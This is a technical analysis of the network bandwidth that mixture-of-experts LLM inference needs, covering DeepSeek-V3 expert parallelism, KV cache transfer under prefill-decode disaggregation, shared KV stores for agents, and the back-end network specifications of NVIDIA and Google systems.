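Memory is part of the reason DeepSeek-V3 needs more than one server. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 GB. DeepSeek serves it on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink, and a server with eight of them has only 640 GB.

DeepSeek uses 18 or 40 servers for a single copy of the model, but two would be enough to hold it. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a model of this size on two servers of eight GPUs each. Memory for the parameters therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek uses so many.

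Spreading the experts across more GPUs leaves more memory on each for KV caches. One routed expert takes up about 2.6 GB across all 58 layers. In a group of 16 GPUs, each would hold 16 routed experts and a copy of the shared one, or about 43 GB of its 80 GB of memory. In DeepSeek's group of 144, each GPU holds two routed experts and the shared one, or about 8 GB, so it can keep many more conversations in memory.

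The larger benefit is probably bigger batches. To run an expert, a GPU has to read all of that expert's parameters from memory, which takes the same time for one token as for a hundred. The A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, performs 312 trillion operations per second and reads 2 terabytes per second from memory. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MegaScale-Infer* that it needs 156 tokens per expert before computation takes as long as reading the parameters. In a model that uses two of eight experts for each token, a batch of 156 gives each expert 39 tokens on average, so the GPU can use at most 25% of its computing power.

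DeepSeek-V3 uses one in 32 of its routed experts for each token, so the same batch would give each expert about five tokens. To give every expert 156 tokens, the operator needs a batch of about 5,000. One GPU can't hold the KV caches for 5,000 long conversations, but 144 GPUs would need to hold only about 35 each. The network lets each expert process tokens from all 144 GPUs.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that each server performs better as more servers join the group. In an overview of its service, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek calls large-scale expert parallelism across servers essential for a model this sparse. For a large MoE model with many users, running the model across several accelerators can perform much better than running separate copies. NVIDIA had a different case in mind when it advised that it performs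 no better.

### DeepSeek's calculation of inference speed

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how fast the network allows such a model to write. They consider a system in which each accelerator holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, eight routed and one shared. Dispatch takes one byte per number and combine takes two, and they round the 7,168 numbers to 7,000. In each layer, an accelerator sends:

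(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 destinations × 7,000 numbers = 6.05 MB

A 400 Gb/s NIC carries 50 GB/s, so dispatch and combine together take 120.96 microseconds.

DeepSeek runs two batches at once so that one can compute while the other communicates. The network has to carry both batches in every layer, which takes 241.92 microseconds per layer. Over 61 layers, that is 14.76 milliseconds per token, so no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second.

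Zhao and colleagues then repeat the calculation for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack whose 72 accelerators can send data to each other at 900 GB/s.

| | 400 Gb/s NIC (50 GB/s) | Rack-scale link (900 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch and combine for one batch | 120.96 µs | 6.72 µs |
| Both batches, one layer | 241.92 µs | 13.44 µs |
| Both batches, 61 layers | 14.76 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Highest speed for one user | about 67 tokens/s | about 1,200 tokens/s |

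These are best cases because the calculation assumes that computation never takes longer than communication. Zhao and colleagues point out that real conversations are often long enough for attention to take most of the time, and then a faster network helps little.

The calculation also assumes that the NIC runs at its full rated speed, but elsewhere the same paper assumes only 40 GB/s because the messages are small. At that speed, the ceiling would fall to about 54 tokens per second. Three of the 61 layers have no routed experts and need no exchange, so leaving them out would raise the original ceiling to about 71 tokens per second.

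The calculation also gives every expert the same number of tokens. In practice some experts receive more tokens than others, so DeepSeek duplicates the busiest ones and revises the selection periodically, for example every ten minutes.

A more serious omission from the formula is the fixed delay of each exchange. *Communicate the Change* (2026) measured a dispatch time of about 65 microseconds with only one token per GPU, whereas the formula gives 40 microseconds for dispatching 32 tokens. *Moebius* (2026) also describes a minimum delay for small messages that dominates when a system has few requests. A lightly loaded service would therefore benefit more from shorter delays than from more bandwidth.

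DeepSeek's actual service was much slower than the ceiling. Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, reports DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours in late February 2025, when users received an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second. By the formula, 200 Gb/s NICs would still allow about 34 tokens per second. As in training, the bandwidth required depends on the speed the operator will accept, and an operator who wants to sell fast answers has a reason to buy much more than 400 Gb/s.

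### When bandwidth is the bottleneck

Sending fewer bytes over the same network has much the same effect as making the network faster. *Communicate the Change* tested this by compressing the data GPUs send each other. With 4,096 tokens per GPU, a sevenfold reduction in bytes made dispatch 5.6 times as fast and combine 4.8 times as fast, so at that batch size the exchange is limited almost entirely by bandwidth.

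Prefill handles batches of this size, since it can process thousands of prompt tokens at once. Decode processes one token per request at each step, so its batches are much smaller. For models with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, *Communicate the Change* estimates that decode becomes limited by bandwidth at about 256 requests per GPU.

DeepSeek was probably below that level. Its decode GPUs averaged 1,850 tokens per second each, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). At 20 to 22 tokens per second per user, that is roughly 90 requests per GPU. The comparison is rough because the threshold depends on the hardware, but it suggests that delay mattered at least as much as bandwidth in DeepSeek's decode.

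Designers of future systems nevertheless plan for far more bandwidth. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) works through an example in which 64 accelerators share the experts and must finish each exchange within 0.5 to 1 millisecond. Each accelerator then needs 117 to 235 GB/s (about 940 to 1,880 Gb/s). That is more than an 800 Gb/s NIC can carry, which is one reason to keep the exchange inside a rack with faster links.

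### Serving systems in production

DeepSeek's 2024 technical report describes a deployment whose smallest unit was 32 GPUs in four servers for prefill and 320 GPUs in 40 servers for decode. The system DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 still used 32 GPUs for prefill, but used 144 GPUs in 18 servers for decode. NVLink connected the GPUs within each server, and 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, a type of RDMA network, connected the servers to each other.

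During the 24 hours that Wenxuecity describes, this service used an average of about 227 servers and a peak of 278 (about 2,200 GPUs). It processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of which were stored in KV caches, and generated 168 billion output tokens. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training, so the same machines and NICs handled both inference and training within a single day.

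Others have since built similar systems with open-source software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how developers of the serving software SGLang ran DeepSeek's model on 12 servers of eight H100s each. *大规模 EP 部署实测*, a Chinese-language account of this deployment, describes a decode group of 72 GPUs in nine servers, with a 400 Gb/s NIC for each GPU. The developers of vLLM, another serving system, report 2,200 tokens per second per H200 with experts spread across many GPUs, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. They credit the gain to better software.

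*ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists several such deployments, including one that runs the model Kimi-K2 on 128 H200s. It treats their size as a problem because an operator can add capacity only in whole units, and one failed GPU can stall an entire unit.

### Average traffic compared with training

In DeepSeek's 144-GPU decode group, every GPU has its own copy of the shared expert, so the network carries each token only to its eight routed experts. At 10 MB per token and 1,850 tokens per second, each GPU sends an estimated 18.5 GB/s, or 148 Gb/s.

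Training the same model sends about as much data per token as decode. In training, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to at most four servers per layer, and only one copy crosses the network to each server. The forward pass therefore sends half as much data as decode, but the backward pass repeats the exchange in reverse, bringing the total back to 172 KB per layer. According to Zhao and colleagues, training takes about 250 billion operations per token. If each GPU performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, as Meta's did for Llama 3, it would process about 1,600 tokens per second.

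| DeepSeek-V3 | Traffic per token in each MoE layer | Tokens per second per GPU | Average bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | up to 172 KB | about 1,600 | up to 128 Gb/s |
| Decode, DeepSeek | up to 172 KB | 1,850 | up to 148 Gb/s |
| Decode, LMSYS | up to 172 KB | about 2,790 | up to 222 Gb/s |
| Prefill, LMSYS | up to 65 KB | about 6,540 | up to 196 Gb/s |

The LMSYS estimates assume the same number of bytes per value as in DeepSeek's system and a prefill group of four servers. All four estimates are somewhat high because some of a token's experts will be on the same server as the token. The training row leaves out gradient and pipeline traffic, but gradients in the earlier Llama example needed an average of only 16 to 24 Gb/s.

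So for this model, an accelerator sends roughly as much expert traffic in inference as in training, and several times as much traffic as a dense model's gradient exchange. An inspector who measured only each NIC's average bandwidth could not tell inference from training.

Training and inference also share software. DeepSeek published its code for these exchanges as *DeepEP*, a library for both. Its documentation gives a single example of dispatch and combine for "model training or inference prefilling", and notes that the backward pass of dispatch is a combine, and vice versa.

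### Ways to reduce the traffic

If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the sender can transmit one copy over the network, and the receiving server can pass it on over NVLink. DeepSeek designed its model to take advantage of this by limiting the router to experts in at most four servers for each token. A token whose eight experts would otherwise be in eight servers therefore needs half as much time on the network.

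DeepSeek uses this method for training and prefill. Forwarding copies adds delay, so in decode each GPU sends directly to the GPUs that hold the experts, even though this increases network traffic. Forwarding can also take up computing power. In training, it and related tasks occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks.

**Lower precision.** DeepSeek halves dispatch traffic by sending one byte per number instead of two. Doing the same for combine would cut the remaining total by a third. Zhao and colleagues tested a compressed format for combine that preserved accuracy well, but they did not adopt it because converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange.

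Overlapping communication with computation reduces the bandwidth an operator needs, although the number of bytes sent stays the same. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dividing the experts into small groups, called waves. While the GPU computes one wave, it receives tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines that overlapped communication and computation less closely.

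*DeepSeek-V4* also reports that, for its larger model, each 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide communication behind 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation, and that bandwidth beyond that brings diminishing returns. At that ratio, a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) NIC could support about 307 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. GPUs rarely reach their peak in decode, where reading from memory takes most of the time, so the NIC may be adequate there. A GPU that runs experts near its peak, as in prefill or training, would need a faster link or other work to overlap with the communication.

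The ratio depends on the model. Wider experts do more computation for each number a token sends, so the network has more time to deliver it. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V3's narrower experts need 1.5 times as much bandwidth for the same computing speed.

**Separating prefill from decode traffic.** Wu and colleagues describe bandwidth between servers as scarce, citing DeepSeek's 50 GB/s between servers and 160 GB/s within them. A large prefill transfer can also delay a small decode transfer that a user is waiting for. *ExpertPlex* therefore sends most prefill traffic once per server along its own path, and gives decode priority where the two must share a link.

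They tested the system on up to three servers of eight H800s with 200 Gb/s per GPU, half of what DeepSeek installed. With GLM-5.1, whose parameters take 756 GB, it handled up to 1.66 times as many requests within the target response times as a system that ran prefill and decode on the same GPUs. The two servers in *Think Before You Grid-Search* have only four 200 Gb/s NICs each, or 100 Gb/s per GPU. Serving a large MoE model across servers therefore doesn't require 400 Gb/s per accelerator, especially if the group is small.

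### Attention and experts on separate machines

Some operators put attention on one set of machines and experts on another because the two stages need different hardware. Attention needs a lot of memory for KV caches, while experts need large batches. In *MegaScale-Infer*, from ByteDance and Peking University, many attention machines feed a shared set of expert machines, so the experts get large batches even when each attention machine handles a modest number of users.

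A token then crosses between the two sets of machines twice in every MoE layer. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, counts 116 crossings per token for DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary expert parallelism has the same number of exchanges, with a dispatch and a combine in each of the 58 layers, but some of a token's experts are on its own accelerator or in its own server. When the machines are split, every copy has to travel to another machine. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, describe the added traffic as small, frequent messages at every layer.

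Zhu and colleagues overlap these transfers with computation by passing several batches back and forth, so that attention machines work on one while expert machines work on another. This works only if a transfer takes less time than the computation on either side. It requires at least three batches if the transfer takes less than half as long as the computation, and at least four if it takes more than half as long. Each server in their main test cluster had eight GPUs and eight 200 Gb/s NICs. On a model with 317 billion parameters, their system produced 1.9 times as many tokens per GPU as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, partly because TensorRT-LLM handled communication between servers poorly.

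According to Hadidi, ByteDance has reported using this approach in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform will run attention on GPUs and experts on separate Groq chips. But it isn't clear that the approach will spread. Hadidi modelled it on four classes of accelerator and found no robust advantage over separating only prefill and decode. It performed better in one case, when the model needed large KV caches and its experts were spread over several small scale-up domains, but larger domains or a faster network reduced that advantage. In simulations by Forys and colleagues, splitting attention from experts in both phases was worthwhile only if the operator could run them on substantially different hardware.

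If the approach spreads, more inference sites will need fast links between machines. These sites may also look unusual to an inspector, with chips and numbers of NICs that vary from row to row. In a second test cluster, Zhu and colleagues used H20 servers with four 400 Gb/s NICs for attention and L40S servers with two for experts.

### How many accelerators exchange tokens

Mixture-of-experts inference may need as much bandwidth per accelerator as training does, but across far fewer accelerators. Published decode groups for DeepSeek's model range from 72 to 320 GPUs, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B as a single job on 16,384 GPUs.

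A decode group also has a natural limit, because once every GPU holds a single expert, additional GPUs can only hold duplicates. DeepSeek's group of 320 had reached this limit, with 256 GPUs for the routed experts and 64 for duplicates and the shared expert.

Separate groups, like separate copies of a smaller model, don't need to exchange data with each other. If DeepSeek had arranged all 278 of its servers into units of four prefill servers and 18 decode servers, it would have had about a dozen units. Within each unit, the prefill servers also have to send KV caches to the decode servers.

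DeepSeek trained the same model with smaller expert groups, of 64 GPUs each, but the groups exchanged gradients and pipeline traffic as parts of one job on 2,048 GPUs.

The difference affects how many switches an operator needs. In DeepSeek's training network, each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to a separate network built from two layers of 64-port switches. This design can join up to 16,384 GPUs. A decode group of 40 servers would need only 40 ports on each network, so one switch per network, or eight in total, would be enough, provided that the servers pass traffic between networks internally.

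This gap in size could shrink, however. The second version of *DeepEP* supports expert groups of up to 2,048 accelerators, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, and operators would have a reason to build groups that large if a model had thousands of experts per layer.

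## Prefill and decode on separate machines and the transfer of the KV cache

Even a model that fits in one server can create traffic between servers if the operator runs prefill on some machines and decode on others, because the prefill machine has to send the KV cache across the network for every request. This arrangement, called prefill-decode disaggregation, has spread quickly. Ojewale (2026) writes in *NetKV* that every major serving framework has adopted it, including SGLang, vLLM and NVIDIA's Dynamo.

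### Why the two phases interfere

In prefill, the GPU uses each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Decode spends most of its time reading from memory. Larger batches let the GPU use each parameter it reads for more tokens, but each request has its own KV cache, so attention in decode remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

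*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated prefill and decode on an H100. Prefill took only 17% longer with 40% less memory bandwidth, and decode took only 22% longer with half the computing power. Each phase therefore leaves an expensive part of the chip underused.

Prefill and decode run on very different timescales. Prefill for a long prompt can occupy a GPU for seconds, while users already reading an answer expect a new token every few hundredths of a second. If the GPU processes both in one batch, those users have to wait for the prompt. Serving systems reduce the wait by cutting prompts into chunks and processing one chunk with each decode step. *RAPID-Serve* (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026) found that chunks of about 1,000 tokens gave 20% more throughput than chunks of 512, but increased the delay between tokens by 30%.

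Separate machines avoid this compromise. They also let the operator split the model differently for each phase, as DeepSeek does with 32-GPU prefill groups and 144-GPU decode groups.

In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at NVIDIA simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations and found that disaggregation helps most with large models, long prompts and short answers, and little with small models or long answers. In simulations by Forys and colleagues, disaggregation raised throughput by up to 1.82 times for AI agents, which accumulate long prompts as they use tools, and by 1.29 times for ordinary chat.

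### From the prompt to the first token

A disaggregated system handles a request roughly as follows:

1. A router receives the prompt and picks a prefill machine and a decode machine. It may prefer machines that already hold the KV cache for the beginning of the prompt.
2. The prefill machine runs the whole prompt through the model layer by layer, and each layer produces keys and values for every token. After the last layer, the machine generates the first token of the answer.
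3. While the GPU computes one layer, the NIC sends the keys and values of the previous layer to the decode machine, usually by RDMA.
4. Once the decode machine has the complete cache, it adds the request to its batch and generates the next token.

In many systems, a slow transfer of the KV cache delays the second token but not the first, which the user sees as soon as prefill produces it. The version of vLLM that Masood and colleagues tested calculates the first token again on the decode machine, so the first token is also held up by the transfer.

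The overlap in step 3 determines how fast the network has to be. If the NIC can send each layer's keys and values in the time the GPU takes to compute the next layer, only the last layer's data remains to be sent when prefill ends, so the user hardly notices the transfer.

### The size of a KV cache

In a standard model, each token adds this much to the cache:

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

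The KV cache holds the keys and values that each layer stores for every token, in separate sets called KV heads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with eight KV heads each. For each token, every head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, at two bytes per number, so the cache takes up 516 KB per token.

Model designers shrink the cache in several ways. In older models, every attention head had its own keys and values, while in Llama several heads share them. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers. Some recent models, called hybrids, use full attention in only a few layers, and the other layers use a fixed-size memory or a limited window of recent tokens.

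| Model | KV cache per token | For a 32,768-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 96-layer example, 64 KV heads | 3.1 MB | 103 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 16.9 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 10.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 2.3 GB |
| Moonshot AI's internal hybrid model | about 22 KB | 0.7 GB |

Zhao and colleagues give the per-token figures for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The 96-layer example comes from *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, worked with Tsinghua University to measure its own model for *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). The hybrid has about a trillion parameters, more than any other named model in the table, and the smallest cache.

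### NVIDIA's bandwidth formulas

Mitra and colleagues derived how much bandwidth each GPU needs if the transfer is to keep up with both phases. In plain terms:

- **sending, per prefill GPU** = KV bytes per token × prompt tokens processed per second ÷ GPUs that share the cache
- **receiving, per decode GPU** = KV bytes per token × prompt tokens arriving per second ÷ GPUs that share the cache

How often new caches arrive at the decode GPUs depends on how quickly requests finish. If a group of decode GPUs handles 100 requests at once and each takes 20 seconds, five finish every second and five new caches have to replace them. Longer answers therefore mean fewer transfers per second. In both formulas, only GPUs that hold different parts of the cache count as sharing it.

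Suppose 16 GPUs run prefill for Llama 3.1 405B at 5,000 tokens per second. At 516 KB per token, they produce 2.6 GB of keys and values every second. Each GPU sends a sixteenth of that, about 0.16 GB/s or 1.3 Gb/s. The assumed speed is realistic. If each GPU performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, and attention is left out, the 16 GPUs could process at most about 7,900 tokens per second, and each would send 2 Gb/s. If the operator split every layer across all 16 GPUs, each of the eight KV heads would be on two of them. Only eight GPUs would then hold different parts of the cache, so the 1.3 Gb/s would double to 2.6 Gb/s.

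DeepSeek-V3 has a much smaller cache but needs more bandwidth, because it uses fewer parameters per token and so processes prompts faster. If we again assume a speed, here 10,000 prompt tokens per second per GPU, each GPU produces 0.7 GB of keys and values per second, or 5.6 Gb/s. At the roughly 6,540 tokens per second that LMSYS achieved, it produces 3.7 Gb/s.

By a similar estimate from DeepSeek's published statistics, a decode GPU receives about 3.8 Gb/s of KV cache. The service processed 3.6 input tokens for each output token, so a GPU generating 1,850 tokens per second must receive the cache for about 6,700 prompt tokens per second.

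All these averages are below 2% of the bandwidth of a 400 Gb/s NIC. DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic can be about 50 times as large as its KV cache transfer for the same prompt tokens.

### Why longer prompts can need less bandwidth

Longer prompts require less network bandwidth for transferring the KV cache, because the GPU produces fewer bytes of cache per second. Doubling a prompt's length doubles the size of its cache but more than doubles the prefill time, since attention compares each token with all earlier ones and its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. A larger model can also lower the bandwidth requirement, because it takes longer to process each token but doesn't necessarily have a proportionally larger cache.

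Measurements in *Prefill-as-a-Service* show that this decline may start only at long prompts. The researchers ran prefill on servers with eight H200 GPUs and recorded how fast each server produced keys and values, in Gb/s:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid) | Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K tokens | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| 8K tokens | 32.9 | 22.4 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
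| 32K tokens | 59.9 | 33.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 128K tokens | 47.8 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

For three of these models, the rate rises with prompt length up to 32K tokens and then falls. Short prompts typically don't give the GPUs enough work to use their full computing power, so at first a longer prompt makes prefill more efficient.

The highest rate, 59.9 Gb/s, is for a whole server. Divided among eight GPUs, it comes to 7.5 Gb/s each, close to the result of the DeepSeek calculation.

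### When the transfer becomes a bottleneck

Mitra and colleagues applied their formulas to DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that data centres already install enough bandwidth to transfer the KV cache. Other researchers describe this transfer as a serious bottleneck. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the conditions they studied.

*SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested slow links, using rented Alibaba cloud machines with 25 Gb/s RDMA connections. Sending the cache for 48,000 prompt tokens took up to 6.5 times as long as computing it. Six prefill GPUs fed a single decode GPU, so all the caches passed through one 25 Gb/s connection. Luo and colleagues also assumed that the prefill machines already had the cache for 75% of each prompt, so they computed only a quarter of the tokens but sent the cache for all of them. This left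 less computation to overlap with the transfer.

A 400 Gb/s connection would be 16 times as fast as the 25 Gb/s one. By simple scaling, the transfer would then take about 40% as long as prefill, so overlapping the two could hide the transfer time. Luo and colleagues kept the slower connection and sent the most important parts of the cache first, which delivered the second token up to 4.3 times as fast.

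**Latency targets.** Ojewale gives the example of a 128K-token prompt for Llama 3 70B. Its cache is about 40 GB, and each of four prefill GPUs sends 10 GB. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, the GPUs would need at least 11 seconds to process the prompt, even without counting attention. If they send the cache during that time, about 7 Gb/s per GPU is enough. If they send it only afterwards, the transfer adds 3.2 seconds at 25 Gb/s, and each GPU needs 400 Gb/s to keep the added wait to 0.2 seconds. As with gradients in training, the bandwidth needed depends mainly on how much of the transfer the software can overlap with computation.

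Ojewale's simulations assume no overlap between prefill and the transfer, so they overstate the delay in systems that send the cache layer by layer. They model 64 GPUs in a fat-tree network with 100 Gb/s within a rack and 25 Gb/s between distant racks. For requests that include long documents, when the router assigned decode machines in turn, the transfer took about one second of an average two-second wait for the first token. A router that took the network into account cut the transfer to 0.62 seconds. Choosing a nearby decode machine can therefore partly make up for lower bandwidth, particularly on an oversubscribed network.

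KV transfers are less regular than gradient exchanges, which repeat at every training step. They start whenever a prompt finishes, so several may arrive at one decode machine together. Calabria and colleagues propose a test in which up to 32 prefill machines each send a 16 MB block to the same port. At 400 Gb/s, one block takes about 0.3 milliseconds and all 32 take about 10 milliseconds. An operator who wants consistently short delays needs some spare capacity for these bursts, although much of the congestion is at the receiving port rather than in the middle of the network.

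The measurements in *RAPID-Serve* are sometimes relevant to choosing serving software but not to sizing a back-end network. Masood and colleagues used four GPUs for prefill and four for decode. Transferring the KV cache between them reduced throughput by an average factor of 1.4 and lengthened the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.9. But all eight GPUs were in one server, so the data never crossed the back-end network, and faster NICs would not have helped.

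In all of these cases, the bandwidth needed for the transfer depends partly on the design of the model's attention. At 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces 23 times as many bytes of KV cache per second as Ring-2.5-1T on the same hardware. An operator could therefore change the bandwidth requirement by switching models, without changing the hardware.

### Shared KV stores and agents

When a user sends a second message in a conversation, the whole earlier text usually goes with it. To avoid processing that text again, the operator can keep its KV cache in ordinary server memory or on disks. A shared KV store makes these caches available to many machines. The store divides each prompt into blocks of tokens, and the router looks for the longest stored sequence that matches the beginning of a new prompt. Only the cache for a matching beginning can be reused, because a token's keys and values depend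 on the tokens before it.

Moonshot AI's Mooncake, a well-known example, combines the memory and disks of many servers into one store that the servers access by RDMA. Moonshot uses it to serve Kimi, and other serving software such as SGLang can also use it.

Reusing a stored KV cache saves computation but not necessarily network traffic. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) points out that the system still has to find the saved blocks and deliver them to the GPU. The bandwidth formulas therefore give too low a result if they count only the tokens that prefill computes.

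This difference is very large for agents. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on coding tasks in which DeepSeek's agents took an average of 157 turns. In an average turn, the model already had a context of about 32,700 tokens and received only 429 new ones, often the output of a tool, so the cache for nearly 99% of the tokens was already in storage. Counting only the new tokens would understate cache transfers by a factor of more than 70.

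The servers in *DualPath* have eight 400 Gb/s NICs for the back-end network, one per GPU, and a single 400 Gb/s NIC for storage. For DeepSeek-V3.2, agentic tasks require about 22 GB of stored cache for every 10^15 operations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need 8.8 GB/s, or 70 Gb/s. Eight of them would need about 560 Gb/s, which is more than the storage NIC can deliver, so the GPUs have to wait for the cache to load.

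Wu and colleagues noticed that the storage NICs of the decode servers were mostly idle. Their system loads part of the KV cache through those NICs and then sends it to the prefill servers over the back-end network. This approach made batch jobs up to 1.87 times as fast and nearly doubled the number of agents the system could serve live. In their setup for DeepSeek's large model, four decode servers supplied two prefill servers. The decode servers' storage NICs could load data at a combined rate of up to 1,600 Gb/s, or 100 Gb/s for each of the 16 prefill GPUs.

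That is an upper limit, but it is well above the 16 to 24 Gb/s that gradients needed in the Llama training example. The KV cache transfer uses spare capacity, and when it competes with the model's own traffic, such as expert traffic, the switches reserve about 99% of the bandwidth for the model's traffic. An operator without a back-end network could buy more storage NICs instead.

The recorded tasks came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on scores given to the text it generates. Heavy KV traffic can therefore also occur during training.

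### Transfer between data centres

At the other extreme, prefill and decode can run in different data centres. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a design in which one cluster of 32 H200 GPUs prefills long prompts, while another of 64 less powerful H20 GPUs prefills short prompts and does all the decoding. A 100 Gb/s connection joins the clusters. Moonshot's hybrid model would use an average of only 13 Gb/s of it, or 0.4 Gb/s per H200. The caches travel by TCP over ordinary Ethernet, without RDMA.

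The whole system would handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s in a single cluster, or about 15% more at the same cost, according to a calculation based on the model's measured speed. The router sends a prompt to the distant cluster only if the prompt has more than about 19,400 new tokens, since long prompts take a lot of computation per byte of cache.

The design depends on a small KV cache. With 32K-token prompts, a prefill cluster of 512 H200s would need about 170 Gb/s of bandwidth for Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid model, but 3.8 Tb/s for MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers consider the second figure unrealistic for a link between data centres. Hybrid models could therefore make disaggregated inference possible even under some caps on bandwidth between groups of accelerators.

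### What kind of network the transfer justifies

Disaggregation is a good reason to install a fast network, but it doesn't by itself justify one built for training. The highest measured rate in the examples is 7.5 Gb/s per GPU, less than a thirteenth of the 100 Gb/s per accelerator that the front-end network in NVIDIA's B300 design provides. Bursts and short deadlines require more bandwidth than the average rate, and agents with a shared KV store may need 50 to 100 Gb/s per GPU. Even then, a server with eight GPUs would need only one or two 400 Gb/s NICs, rather than one for each GPU.

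The transfer also needs little bandwidth from the upper layers of switches. Each cache goes from one small group of GPUs to another, and the router can often choose a nearby group. Ojewale simulated oversubscription of up to 8:1 between distant racks. When other traffic also took up 40% of the network's capacity, the average wait for the first token was about three seconds with the best router. That is slow for a chatbot but acceptable for many other tasks.

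A shared KV store is a partial exception. It becomes more useful as more machines can reach it, which gives an inference operator a reason to connect many servers, and perhaps a whole site. But those connections can run at the speed of the storage network, as they do in DeepSeek's servers, where eight GPUs share 400 Gb/s.

Disaggregation alone therefore does not explain why a site would have 400 Gb/s or more for every accelerator. If the site serves a large MoE model, expert traffic can explain it. If the site serves a mid-sized model that fits in a single server, the operator more likely bought a standard server design, rents the machines to others, or trains on them.

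## The networks installed in training systems and in inference systems

NVIDIA and Google publish details of the systems they sell for training, inference or both. The table compares six of them. All bandwidths are per accelerator, and scale-up bandwidth is given for one direction.

| System | Maker's stated use | Accelerators in scale-up domain | Scale-up bandwidth | Back-end bandwidth | Oversubscription |
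|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX PRO server | Inference, fine-tuning | 8 | PCIe only | 200 Gb/s | 1:1 |
| NVIDIA HGX B300 | Inference, training | 8 | 900 GB/s | 800 Gb/s | 1:1 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | Inference, training | 72 | 900 GB/s | 800 Gb/s | 1:1 |
| Google Ironwood | Training, inference | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | about 100 Gb/s | not given |
| Google TPU 8t | Large-scale training | 9,600 | 1,200 GB/s | 400 Gb/s | 1:1 |
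| Google TPU 8i | Inference | 1,152 | 1,200 GB/s | not given | not given |

NVIDIA's two fastest designs serve both training and inference. Google separates training from inference more sharply, but the clearest difference is in the scale-up network rather than the back-end network.

### NVIDIA's server codes and designs

NVIDIA's server codes give the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and NICs, followed by the back-end bandwidth per GPU. The code for an HGX B300 server is 2-8-9-800.

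NVIDIA's *Key building blocks of Enterprise Reference Architectures* gives the intended uses of several older configurations. The 2-4-3-200 is for graphics, inference with medium-sized models, and training or fine-tuning small ones. The 2-8-5-200 is for inference with medium to large models, and for training and fine-tuning. The 2-8-9-400 is for inference with models that need a whole server, and for training small or large models, depending on the size of the cluster. All three are intended for both inference and training, so the last number is a better guide to the size of the models than to whether the customer will train them or run inference.

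The newer designs are similar. NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* for HGX B300 servers covers clusters of 256 to 1,024 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* for the GB300 NVL72 covers two to eight racks, or 144 to 576 GPUs. NVIDIA describes both as optimised for inference and training. In both, each GPU has 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, split between two 400 Gb/s links to separate network planes.

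The two designs have the same back-end bandwidth per GPU, although NVLink joins eight GPUs in one and 72 in the other. Expert traffic in inference would need much less back-end bandwidth in the 72-GPU rack, because most of it could stay inside the rack. NVIDIA more likely chose one NIC speed for every customer who buys this generation of GPU than sized the back-end for that traffic.

RTX PRO servers use the slower 2-8-5-200 configuration. NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* for these servers, a separate document with the same title, describes the design as suited to inference and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so even this design is not only for inference.

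All three networks are non-blocking, as the parts lists show. For 576 GPUs in GB300 racks, NVIDIA lists 1,152 cables from the GPUs to the leaf switches and another 1,152 from the leaves to the spine. For 256 GPUs in RTX PRO servers, 64 cables run from the servers to each of two switches, and 64 more join the switches to each other. A non-blocking network for 256 GPUs takes only two switches, so it is weak evidence of what the operator plans to do. Such networks become expensive, and therefore better evidence, only in much larger clusters.

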